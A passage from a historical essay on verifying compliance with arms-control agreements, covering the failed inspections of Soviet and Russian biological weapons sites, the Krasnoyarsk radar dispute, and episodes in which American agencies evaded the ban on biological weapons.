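At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the main aerosol test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly calls spurious. An aerosol chamber is a sealed room where researchers release germs as a fine mist, for instance to see whether animals that breathe it fall ill. Vaccine developers may need one, but they have little reason to test whether germs survive an explosion. Obolensk also had a chamber for explosive tests, and the two sides argued over how closely the visitors could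 inspect it.

At the virus institute Vector in Koltsovo, Siberia, technical staff told the visitors that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Only two laboratories in the world, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold the smallpox virus at the time. The officials could not explain why Vector had it, or why researchers were testing viruses of the same family in an aerosol chamber that could disperse them by explosion.

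At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines ground salt. Such machines can also grind dried germs into a powder fine enough to reach the lungs. The team visited a fourth institute, at Chekhov, but Kelly records no incident there.

Kelly admits that none of the visits produced a "smoking gun". Nearly every machine had some innocent use, so the poor explanations were better evidence than the equipment. An institute that really ground salt would have had orders and delivery notes, but the visitors had no chance to examine documents. The disagreement at Koltsovo was the most revealing moment, because the technicians had no obvious reason to invent the smallpox research that their superiors had a clear motive to deny. Alibek, who took part on the Soviet side, confirmed after his defection that his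 colleagues had deceived the visitors.

Gorbachev's original invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to make visits of their own. In December 1991 they toured four American sites: the Dugway test range in Utah, the army's medical institute at Fort Detrick, the old arsenal at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania. They found derelict weapons-filling lines and dilapidated storage bunkers from the programme that Nixon had ended in 1969, and accused the United States of keeping a mothballed capability. The ruins were weak evidence for that charge, but the test grids at Dugway were in working order. Kelly explains the grids as part of the defensive effort for the 1991 Gulf War, though a Soviet officer had as much reason to doubt this explanation as Kelly had to doubt the one about salt.

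### Yeltsin's admission and his decree

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month, leaving Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, in charge of what remained of the programme. In 1992, under American pressure, he publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. According to Leitenberg, he also admitted that it had continued until March 1992, into the first months of his own government. In April he issued a decree prohibiting offensive work. He also let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk, and they traced the 1979 outbreak to the military site.

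Yeltsin also promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it. Leitenberg finds that he did neither. The same officers had advised him in January to keep the programme going. Many of them later ran Russia's biological defence programme and the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament, according to the *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

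By August another defector had told Western governments that the work was continuing. On 22 August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, protested to Moscow. Officials of the three countries met there on 10 and 11 September. Their joint statement, archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), names Berdennikov as the head of the Russian delegation. He had received the Western protest in May 1990.

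### What the Trilateral Statement promised

In the statement, published on 14 September 1992, the three governments noted that Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the Defence Ministry department responsible. Russia also reported cutting the staff of its military biological programmes by half and research funding by 30 per cent. Both cuts left some staff and funding in place, which is hard to reconcile with the programme having ended, though some of what remained may have been defensive.

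Russia agreed to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets. According to the State Department's announcement, also archived by FAS, working groups would discuss visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and taping. The announcement supports the reading that Russia had agreed to negotiate about these sites, which is weaker than Leitenberg's reading that it had committed to open the Defence Ministry's facilities. The US government's information agency nevertheless ran a report by Dybvik (1992) under the headline *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, which suggested that the matter was settled.

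### How the talks failed

The first test was an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into the institute in Leningrad, by then renamed St Petersburg. A commission of senior Russian academics met there from 18 to 21 November 1992, with British and American observers. The observers asked the questions while the academics watched. Officials from Biopreparat and the health and defence ministries sat in but took little part. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on. Kelly writes that the observers left deeply frustrated by the work still under way and by the superficial inquiry.

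By May 1993 the three governments had agreed on detailed rules for visiting non-military sites, including managed access, which limited recording and sampling. Visitors would give 24 hours' notice, though in practice they often gave it on a Friday for a visit on Monday. The visits came in batches of four. Between autumn 1993 and January 1994, the British and Americans saw plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, and went back to Obolensk. (Kelly dates the first pair to October, but a British minister told Parliament it was September, according to Hansard (1994).)

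At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations of concern shared the plants' grounds. The Russians defined each site by its legal owner, so visitors allowed into one building could not enter the next. They offered access to the neighbouring organisations only if the visitors gave up visits to other sites. At Pokrov they denied that a nearby research institute was connected with the plant. Even so, at these three plants the teams found large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and safety equipment far beyond what the current work required.

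In February 1994 Russian visitors went in turn to two sites of the drug company Pfizer, in Indiana and Connecticut, and to a government animal disease laboratory in New York State. In March they visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Evans handled the visit comfortably with help from government advisers. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and admitted the visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The American drug industry stayed angry for years, and Kelly counts that anger among the reasons the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the convention in 2001.

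The diplomats then argued over the rules for future visits. In London in April 1994 they discussed a code called the "Rules of the Road", which would have limited each visit to two days, kept the narrow definition of a site, and required both sides to agree on the purpose beforehand. The Americans and British handed over confidential accounts of their own past programmes. Russia gave nothing in return until a meeting in Moscow that October, and its presentation then fell well short of what the others expected. At that meeting the diplomats also discussed how to define a military biological facility. The definition mattered a great deal because Russia had promised access only to non-military facilities, so any site it could classify as military was closed to visitors.

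The negotiators also disagreed about facilities outside the three countries, including those in other former Soviet republics. In October 1995 they listed sites active before 1975 as another unresolved issue. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never answered.

Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks and says Yeltsin ignored repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. Kelly agrees that Russia's refusal to open its military sites was a major cause, but he also describes a shared lack of resolve, because Washington and London had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. Primakov's unanswered letter supports Kelly's account. The Russian military had good reason to let the arguments about definitions drag on, since its sites would receive no visitors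 in the meantime.

### Who opened their doors

The results differed depending on which agency owned the laboratory. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry laboratories to civilian work, and Leitenberg reports that the money gave foreigners access and assurance that the work there had become legitimate. Kelly was less sure in 2002, noting that many of the senior directors involved in the illegal work still ran their institutes and that Obolensk had changed partly because it was short of money. Still, an institute that depends on foreign grants has a reason to admit its funders.

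The Defence Ministry's three main laboratories, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), had no such need. No visit reached them, and they were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. American policy sometimes weakened the method that had worked. In April 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention. Rissanen (2002) reported that this hampered the Pentagon's programme to reduce the threat from Russia's weapons complex. Penalties for the army's secrecy could therefore hinder work with laboratories that had begun to open.

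Yeltsin's sincerity is uncertain, since Leitenberg calls him inept and uninterested. Even if he was sincere, his promise would have been good evidence about the sites whose managers needed him or foreign money, but very weak evidence about the three laboratories whose commanders needed neither. Dismissing those commanders would have been a more credible signal, because it would have made enemies in the army that he could not easily placate. By the end of 1992 he had replaced none of them, and some were supervising their own disarmament. An observer who had become more hopeful about the military sites in April should by then have returned to roughly the earlier estimate. Even when a leader sincerely orders an army to stop, someone outside the army has to be able to check whether it has.

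### Kelly's lessons for inspecting dual-use work

Most of the eight lessons Kelly drew concern dual-use work, meaning that the same building can serve peaceful or military ends. A data centre that trains AI models for both hospitals and an army would raise the same problem. Kelly thought inspectors could not judge a dual-use site from its equipment alone and needed something to compare it with, ideally the suspected state's full account of its past work, which it could give in confidence. The convention's annual declarations ask only about research and development since 1946, which he considered far too little.

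Without such an account, the visitors had to rely on satellite images and defectors. From these they learned what to look for and which explanations to doubt. But their conclusions depended on how much each analyst trusted the intelligence. Western experts with the same observations disagreed about whether the Russian programme was operating, dormant or beyond revival.

Managed access was particularly disappointing. Kelly argued that it works only when the host cooperates a great deal in other ways. A host who locks one room and explains everything else convincingly may be protecting a trade secret. Suspicion grows if the host also gives an implausible explanation, such as that the mill next door grinds salt. Surprise also put the wrong side at a disadvantage. The government-owned Russian sites had prepared for their visitors, while the American firms were caught off guard and resented it.

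Kelly wished that Britain and the United States had resisted reciprocal visits more firmly, because these let Moscow shift attention to Western sites and make accusations of its own. He conceded that they kept the process going, and that Soviet officials probably needed them to persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit foreigners. This concession seems stronger than his objection, because Gorbachev could have stopped the visits at any time, and a demand for one-sided inspections would have given his generals a strong reason to urge him to do so.

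He concluded pessimistically that no inspection procedure devised so far could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good, and that only a full confession by Russia could.

### The current finding and Russia's answer

In its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the convention, and that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. American officials define a state biological weapons programme as one that the country's leaders have approved, so the department is accusing the Kremlin as well as the army.

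The conclusion goes further than the public evidence, which consists mainly of expensive renovations at the Defence Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad and continued secrecy. Russia's annual declarations have never mentioned testing at its military sites, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. A purely defensive laboratory might also need new buildings. The secrecy is harder to excuse, given what those sites did before 1992, but it does not show what they do now. The rest of the evidence is presumably classified. The two governments did not discuss this in 2024.

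In February 2026, European governments added another accusation, linking the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny to epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, and the FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, both discuss it. Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence about the army's laboratories, because the KGB had a separate programme, code-named Flute, in institutes of the Soviet health ministry to develop poisons for assassinations.

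Russia denies having a stockpile or doing any illegal work, and makes accusations of its own. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's biological defence troops, cited newly declassified American documents as proof that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military work. As he described them, the documents showed where laboratories had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola, which public health laboratories also study. RT's *МИД* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry official demanded answers on the same subject at the UN in October. The general and the diplomat agree with each other, but their predecessors also agreed with each other in 1990.

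*Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, written by a lecturer at a Moscow veterinary academy for the Russian International Affairs Council, makes a better argument. It points out that Washington ended the negotiations on inspections in 2001, and calls Washington's accusations against Russia a double standard. It also notes that in 2022 Russia took its own charges about Ukraine to the Security Council, where only Russia and China voted for its draft resolution. The complaint about 2001 is fair, but it has no bearing on what happens at Sergiyev Posad.

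In October 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of the death (Atlantic Council, *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory*, 2026). The State Department formally asked Moscow for information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). The convention still gives the United States no right to inspect the institute.

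## The Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites could see, 1983 to 1989

The 1972 treaty on missile defences did not provide for inspections either. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote collection. In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction in the middle of Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. It was thirty storeys high, so it could be detected without an inspection. Moscow gave a misleading explanation for six years, until Shevardnadze admitted the breach in October 1989. Nine months later he told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

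### Why the treaty said where a radar could stand

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two sites against incoming missiles, and a later amendment cut this to one. This left most of each country's territory undefended, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. The main worry was that one side would quietly prepare a nationwide defence and then complete it quickly. A factory can make interceptor missiles out of sight, but the large battle-management radars that direct them take years to build.

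Early-warning radars, which only detect an attack, can look much the same as radars that direct a missile defence, and both countries needed them. Article VI of the ABM Treaty therefore allowed each to deploy new ones only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border facing outward can detect incoming missiles, but it is easy to destroy and badly placed to direct a defence of the interior. The American arms control analyst Michael Krepon adds in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that by agreeing to such limits, the two governments showed each other that they accepted their own vulnerability.

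The new radar broke both parts of the rule. It stood near Yeniseysk, in the Krasnoyarsk region, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border, and its antenna faced north-east across Siberia. Moscow answered that the station would track satellites, and the treaty did not limit where such radars could stand. Krepon calls this story "not entirely false", and photographs could not disprove a claim about purpose. But the station looked like a known type of Soviet early-warning radar, and it faced a gap in the Soviet warning network, which did not cover missiles launched from submarines in the Pacific. A satellite tracker would be unlikely to have both features by chance.

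### From detection to dismantling

American officials asked Moscow in 1983 to stop construction, according to a secret report described in the Washington Times (Gertz, 1985, *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*). Work continued, and the Reagan administration put the radar at the centre of its list of Soviet treaty violations. The administration wanted missile defences of its own, so it had a motive to find the treaty broken. Paul Warnke, President Jimmy Carter's former chief arms negotiator, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American team that negotiated the treaty, had the opposite motive. Both still said publicly that the radar was a violation, which was better evidence than the administration's list.

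Soviet officials privately agreed with the charge by Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, that the radar violated Article VI. In a note dated 24 December 1986, which the National Security Archive has published, Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the article because its antenna faced inward.

In September 1987 Moscow let three members of the US House of Representatives tour the unfinished station. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, in the Los Angeles Times, expressed surprise that the tour took place at all and suggested that it might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. A government that opens a secret site normally gives up a lot to send a signal, but Moscow gave up less than it seemed to, because satellites had already shown the Americans where the radar stood and which way it faced.

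Two months later six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, signed a paper on how to answer the American charges at a coming summit. In the National Security Archive's translation, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, they did not argue that the radar would track satellites. They proposed to mothball it if Washington mothballed its own new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. They called "all other" American accusations biased and untrue, which comes close to conceding this one. Their complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some merit because both radars stood outside American territory, but Washington replied that it was modernising stations older than the treaty.

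The two governments reviewed the treaty in Geneva in August 1988. In a closing statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), the American delegation complained that Moscow would correct its violations only in return for unacceptable concessions. Washington also declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar came down. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* that Washington was considering whether to call the radar a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

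That autumn, Shevardnadze urged Secretary of State George Shultz to accept a plan to turn the station into a space centre, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* lists ways to save face that Shultz offered him, such as building a space facility on the site after demolishing the radar, or issuing a joint U.S.-Soviet statement in support of the treaty. In October Moscow stopped construction and handed the station to the Academy of Sciences. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become a matter of "face", since the Americans were determined to extract an admission that the Russians were just as determined not to give.

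In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush, agreeing to dismantle the station without conditions. The same month, in Wyoming, Shevardnadze told Baker that it was an early-warning radar and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and economy. *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* (Los Angeles Times) reported that on 23 October Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had been "an open violation" of the treaty. Seven months passed before American officials saw evidence that the demolition had begun, according to *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

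### What the leadership knew

Shevardnadze also told the deputies that the leadership had taken four years to learn the whole truth about the station. He and Gorbachev had taken office in 1985, so this account cleared them both.

Other parts of Shevardnadze's *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1989) make such ignorance easier to believe. He recalled that in 1979 he and Gorbachev, then junior members of the Politburo, had learned from the radio and newspapers that Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan. But Katayev had recorded the radar's violation in December 1986, and in November 1987 Shevardnadze had signed the paper on how to trade the station away. Perhaps he meant that the leaders were slow to learn how the army had chosen the site. If he meant that they did not learn until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, that is inconsistent with the papers.

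The best inside account of the choice is *The Big Five* (1995) by Savel'yev and Detinov, who both helped make Soviet arms control policy. In the passages Krepon quotes, they report that the defence minister, Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Yeniseysk after much internal debate because it would cost less. A lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and nothing to support construction. Yeniseysk was closer to railways and electric power, and planners believed one radar there could do the work of two farther out. According to Savel'yev and Detinov, nobody at the time imagined "such serious political complications".

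Detinov was a general, and thrift is a more flattering explanation than a secret plan for missile defence, but it fits the direction of the antenna and what Shevardnadze told Baker. American hardliners had taken the radar as proof that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. They were right that it broke the treaty but probably wrong about the reason. The satellite images were almost conclusive evidence of the breach, but much weaker evidence of the motive.

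### Five bodies with unequal knowledge

The "Big Five" was a commission that the Politburo set up in 1969 to supervise arms negotiations. It included the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the Central Committee and the Military Industrial Commission, and a lower-level group from the same bodies prepared its papers. The signatories of the November 1987 paper came from the same five bodies. Yazov signed for the Defence Ministry, Shevardnadze for the Foreign Ministry, Viktor Chebrikov for the KGB and Yuri Maslyukov for the Military Industrial Commission. Zaikov and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, were both Central Committee secretaries. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, likewise concludes from Katayev's papers that Soviet positions came out of bargaining among the military, the defence industry and political leaders.

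The diplomats therefore had a formal part in the decisions, but for much of the period they depended on the army for facts. At a 1994 conference of former American and Soviet officials, Dobrynin said that no Soviet diplomat, however senior, knew the country's military doctrine, and that every figure for Soviet nuclear weapons in the talks came from the Americans (transcript prepared by Savranskaya and Welch, 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). In a later session, also published by the National Security Archive, he added that diplomats used Western names for Soviet weapons because the Soviet names were secret. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to let negotiators see a bomber they were discussing, and found that it was impossible. He recalled that even in the commission the military gave the impression that "they had all the knowledge", while the civilians' job was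 to discuss relations with Washington.

Dobrynin told some of this for laughs and admitted he was exaggerating. He also had a reason to present diplomats as ignorant of what the army did. But he praised the commission as a great service to the diplomats, which suggests they had known even less without it. If he was broadly right, agreement among the five bodies on a technical claim added little evidence beyond the army's own statement.

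### The general who did not want civilians to hear

A story from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in Helsinki in 1969, illustrates the same point. Allison (1974) tells it in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, a review of the journalist John Newhouse's history of the talks. At a formal session, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, confused the huge Soviet SS-9 missile with the much smaller American Minuteman. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer, interrupted to correct him. Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to "discontinue talking so specifically about Soviet military hardware", because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

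Newhouse relied heavily on American officials, so the wording is probably an American's recollection of a private remark. Ogarkov's American counterpart, General Royal Allison, does not mention the request in his long interview for WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, but he tells a similar story. A young American captain asked a Soviet officer what his side called its missiles, and the officer said they had no names. When the captain asked how the officer's friends knew which missile he meant, the officer looked at the sky and answered, "They know." Allison also says that such conversations with foreigners would previously have amounted to treason for a Soviet officer.

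His anecdote and Dobrynin's testimony make Ogarkov's request believable, though not its exact words. But this is evidence about 1969, and only weak evidence about later years. By 1985 American negotiators found Soviet civilians much better informed and more in control of the talks than the military, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet style of negotiation*. Anyone who cites Ogarkov to show that Shevardnadze knew nothing about the radar is using evidence that was almost twenty years old.

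### The visible violation and the hidden one

Satellites changed what Soviet officials could discuss with one another. Central Committee staff rebuked Karpov for raising biological weapons, but rebuking someone for raising the radar would have been pointless, because American newspapers had been describing it for years. Shevardnadze could therefore sign a paper about giving it up.

But construction continued for five years after Washington first protested. The visible evidence made the false story harder to sustain but did not end the violation. Gorbachev changed course because he wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and the Americans would not conclude one while the radar stood. Admitting the breach also removed an argument for Reagan's programme to build missile defences in space, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted. The quiet Western protests about biological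 weapons carried no comparable consequence.

The radar was also easier to give up. It had never operated, and an enemy could have destroyed it early in a war. The army lost one unfinished station and remained free to build others on the border, whereas the directors of the biological institutes would have lost their work if they had revealed their secret.

Admitting to a radar in the wrong place was embarrassing, but less shameful than admitting to breeding plague for war would have been. Ustinov had died in 1984, so Gorbachev's government could present the station as an inherited mistake. The biological work, however, was still going on under Gorbachev, and the men who had denied it were still in office.

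Since all these things differed at once, the two cases cannot show how much of the outcome was due to satellites. Military value and shame might have kept the biological programme secret for years even if its purpose had been easier to see. The comparison does help in judging how far to trust Shevardnadze. In the October speech he called for "preventing any divergence between words and actions" and praised honesty as an eternal value, yet the following August he delivered the false denial about biological weapons. The radar admission was good evidence that Moscow would demolish the radar, because the Americans could watch, but poor evidence about laboratories they could not see into.

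## American agencies and the biological weapons ban, 1969 to 2001

American agencies also worked against their government's promise to give up biological weapons, and some hid it for years. They did so even though reporters and Senate committees in the United States could investigate the army and the intelligence services, as nobody could in the Soviet Union.

### A promise the Pentagon had asked for

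On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. That April, his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review that led to the decision, according to the National Security Archive. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, later told the Senate's Church Committee that Nixon had essentially approved a memorandum from Laird (*Intelligence Activities*, 1976). By Leonard's account, Laird thought the country would be safer without the weapons.

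Foreign governments had good reason to believe the promise because the department that owned the weapons had recommended giving them up. Washington also backed the promise by destroying its stocks and converting the factories.

Nixon's announcement did not clearly cover toxins, the poisons that living things make. On 14 February 1970 he extended his decision to them and ordered the destruction of all stocks not needed for defensive research.

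### A false programme for Moscow

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army sent Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons, and they continued after Nixon renounced biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, and other American agencies knew nothing about the deception. His 2013 slides for the University of Maryland name Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom the Americans had recruited, as one channel for the earlier deception.

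A White House committee under Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was supposed to oversee covert operations, but some FBI operations fell outside its authority. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, learned of the operation by chance, when the FBI briefed a group at the State Department and one person there alerted the council. The council informed the CIA, and the operation ended by mid-1971. (Leitenberg testified to Congress that the council learned of it early that year, but the slides date the FBI's briefing to the middle of the year.) Leitenberg could not establish whether the FBI sent Moscow a final message to explain why the reports had stopped.

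During the same period Washington invited minister-level Soviet officials to see the converted laboratories, and they responded with disdain. They may have been uninterested, but any who had seen the double agent's reports would have had reason to think the visits were staged. A secret report that an agent appears to have stolen seems more trustworthy than a presidential speech, because the other side apparently did not want anyone to read it. In this case American officials had written the secret report for Soviet readers, and the speech was true. Observers should therefore ask who could have planted hidden evidence before giving it extra weight.

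Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did. *Polyakov's Run* (2000), by Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and specialist on Soviet policy, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists under a subheading that raised the question of whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever". In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in the Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

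Both statements can be true, because a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax in the belief that it was keeping up. The evidence against any larger effect is that none of the surviving accounts of the 1971 decision mentions the American reports, and nobody Leitenberg interviewed had heard of them. The party papers he consulted do not mention them either, but these date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about 1971. Soviet intelligence also never found a place where a secret American programme could have been operating. Zilinskas cites Garthoff, who found an index entry for a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American programme. Moscow was therefore already responding to its beliefs about American weapons while those weapons still existed. On balance, the deception probably did not cause the Soviet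 violation, though it gave people who wanted to violate the ban a useful argument.

### The toxin in the storeroom

The CIA had worked with the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1952, in a project code-named MKNAOMI. The agency wanted a quicker suicide device than the cyanide pill that American agents carried during the Second World War. When Gary Powers was shot down in his U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960, he was carrying a tiny drill coated with shellfish toxin and hidden in a silver dollar. The CIA also acquired darts and a silent electric pistol to fire them. Only two or three of its officers at a time had clearance for the work, and by the late 1960s they mainly maintained a stockpile that the army held for them.

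Nixon's orders ended the project. In mid-February 1970 Nathan Gordon, the chemist who headed the CIA branch responsible, drafted a memorandum on the stockpile for the agency's director, Richard Helms, which included the option of moving the materials to a private laboratory. Gordon's superior, Sidney Gottlieb, decided not to send it, and Gordon told Fort Detrick that the army could dispose of everything. A few days later an army official called to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its five grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon consulted his two colleagues, accepted, and put the toxin in a freezer in a locked storeroom in Washington. He did not tell his superiors (Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*).

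He received more than he expected, because the containers also held over five grams that apparently belonged to the army, bringing the total to about 11 grams. Edward Schantz, the Fort Detrick scientist who had purified much of the toxin, estimated that this was a third of all the toxin ever made, and enough to kill 55,000 people by injection. The storeroom also contained eight milligrams of cobra venom.

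Gordon testified that he and his staff considered shellfish toxin a chemical and therefore outside Nixon's orders on biological weapons. Schantz said there was "no question whatsoever" that the orders covered it. Gordon's own draft also counts against him, because it listed the toxin in a stockpile of "biological warfare agents." When CIA investigators first questioned him, he said the toxin had been too expensive and difficult to make to throw away. That seems the likelier motive, and it is an ordinary one that does not depend on a secret policy.

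Gordon also denied ever receiving an order to destroy the CIA's stock. He had earlier told investigators that his chief instructed him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, and that he passed this on without mentioning the toxin he had already taken. Helms and his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, remembered giving clear instructions, but the CIA could find no record confirming the destruction. Helms told the senators that the president's directive on toxins was too secret to show to junior staff, although Nixon had announced the policy to the press.

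On 9 January 1970 the army ordered Fort Detrick's laboratories in writing to submit complete inventories, and it later added toxins to the list, a Pentagon lawyer told the Church Committee. Even so, some of the army's toxin went to Washington. Schantz had supplied Fort Detrick's Special Operations Division with perhaps 10 or 15 grams over the years. When he asked the division for its remaining toxin to use in public health research, he received a tenth of a gram and assumed that was all it had. The written orders made evasion harder, but they relied on laboratories to report their stocks truthfully.

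### From a tip to a public hearing

An internal review led the CIA to the toxin. In 1973 the agency began asking its staff to report any past activity that might be questionable, and William Colby, who became director that year, repeated the request. In late April 1975 an officer who was not directly involved told Colby about the link with Fort Detrick. On 20 May searchers found the toxin in an eight-by-ten-foot storeroom. The CIA notified the White House and, in June, the Church Committee, which was already investigating the intelligence agencies and could summon witnesses.

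At the first hearing, on 16 September, Colby was candid about the main facts, but he described one purpose of the project as support for "offensive and defensive" warfare. The committee's lawyer then had him read out the CIA's 1967 statement of objectives, which did not mention defence. Under questioning, Colby agreed that the CIA had also wanted the toxin for offensive purposes, that it had done no research on it after 1970, and that keeping it had violated the president's directive. Helms and Gordon also contradicted each other under oath, within two days. Internal investigators would have had less reason to expose this contradiction, since it made the agency's leadership look careless or its staff look dishonest.

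Helms called the affair "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. Church replied in effect that ambiguity plagued the agency. Neither could know how typical it was. The CIA had never inventoried the room, and it found the toxin only because one officer volunteered information five years after the order. If the people keeping a similar stock had stayed silent, it might have remained hidden much longer.

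The United States was probably not yet in breach of the BWC when the toxin was discovered in May 1975. The convention had come into force only in late March, and its nine-month deadline for destroying stocks had not passed. One could argue, however, that the ban on retaining weapons applied at once. Leonard testified that keeping toxin in reserve for any use that was not peaceful would be illegitimate. If nobody had looked, the United States would clearly have been in breach by the end of December. The president and the CIA director would not have known, but under the rules on state responsibility their ignorance would have been no defence.

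Church told the hearing that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after a "solemn international commitment". He was wrong about the treaty, which diplomats had not yet drafted in 1970. But Nixon's announcements were public and specific, and came from a head of state. Similar features helped persuade the International Court of Justice in 1974 that France had bound itself to stop its nuclear tests. No court has considered whether Nixon's announcements bound the United States.

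Leonard did not expect the discovery to deter other governments from arms agreements with Washington, because they would see that its leaders had not ordered the evasion, but he expected them to be less willing to accept an American assurance in place of detailed rules. He conceded that the United States had signed the convention knowing that it could not check what others were doing, and added that "we could not know about our own situation". He proposed an unclassified written order that would reach the people who handled the materials, with each official certifying that his office complied. He had heard that the army did something similar for the treaty on missile defences.

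### Building a bomb to understand it

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret projects that copied steps an enemy might take to make germ weapons (Miller, Engelberg and Broad 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*). These projects raised a harder question than the previous episode, because the officials involved had asked lawyers whether they could proceed.

Under the first, Clear Vision, the CIA set out in 1997 to study the small Soviet bombs that spread germs as a fine mist. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy them. When its spies could not obtain one, it had a model built that lacked a fuse and some other parts, and tested how well the model dispersed harmless substances in different atmospheric conditions. In the second, Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy,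 to find out how easily terrorists could do the same. They also used harmless substitutes for dangerous germs.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, ran Project Jefferson. Russian scientists had published findings that a modified anthrax strain defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters, and American officials wanted to know whether it would also defeat the vaccine they were giving their own soldiers. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but never sent one, so the agency planned to make the strain at a contractor's laboratory in Ohio. According to the State Department's *Defense Department Report, September 4* (2001), the agency was still studying whether this was feasible.

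Government lawyers disagreed mainly about the mock bomb. The BWC's exception for protective work applies to germs. Its ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no similar exception but covers only equipment designed "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The CIA's lawyers argued that the mock bomb was legal because its purpose was defensive, and an assessment led by a White House lawyer agreed. After the tests ended in 2000, a State Department official argued that the treaty forbade building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. The government did not settle the question, and the CIA closed the project that year.

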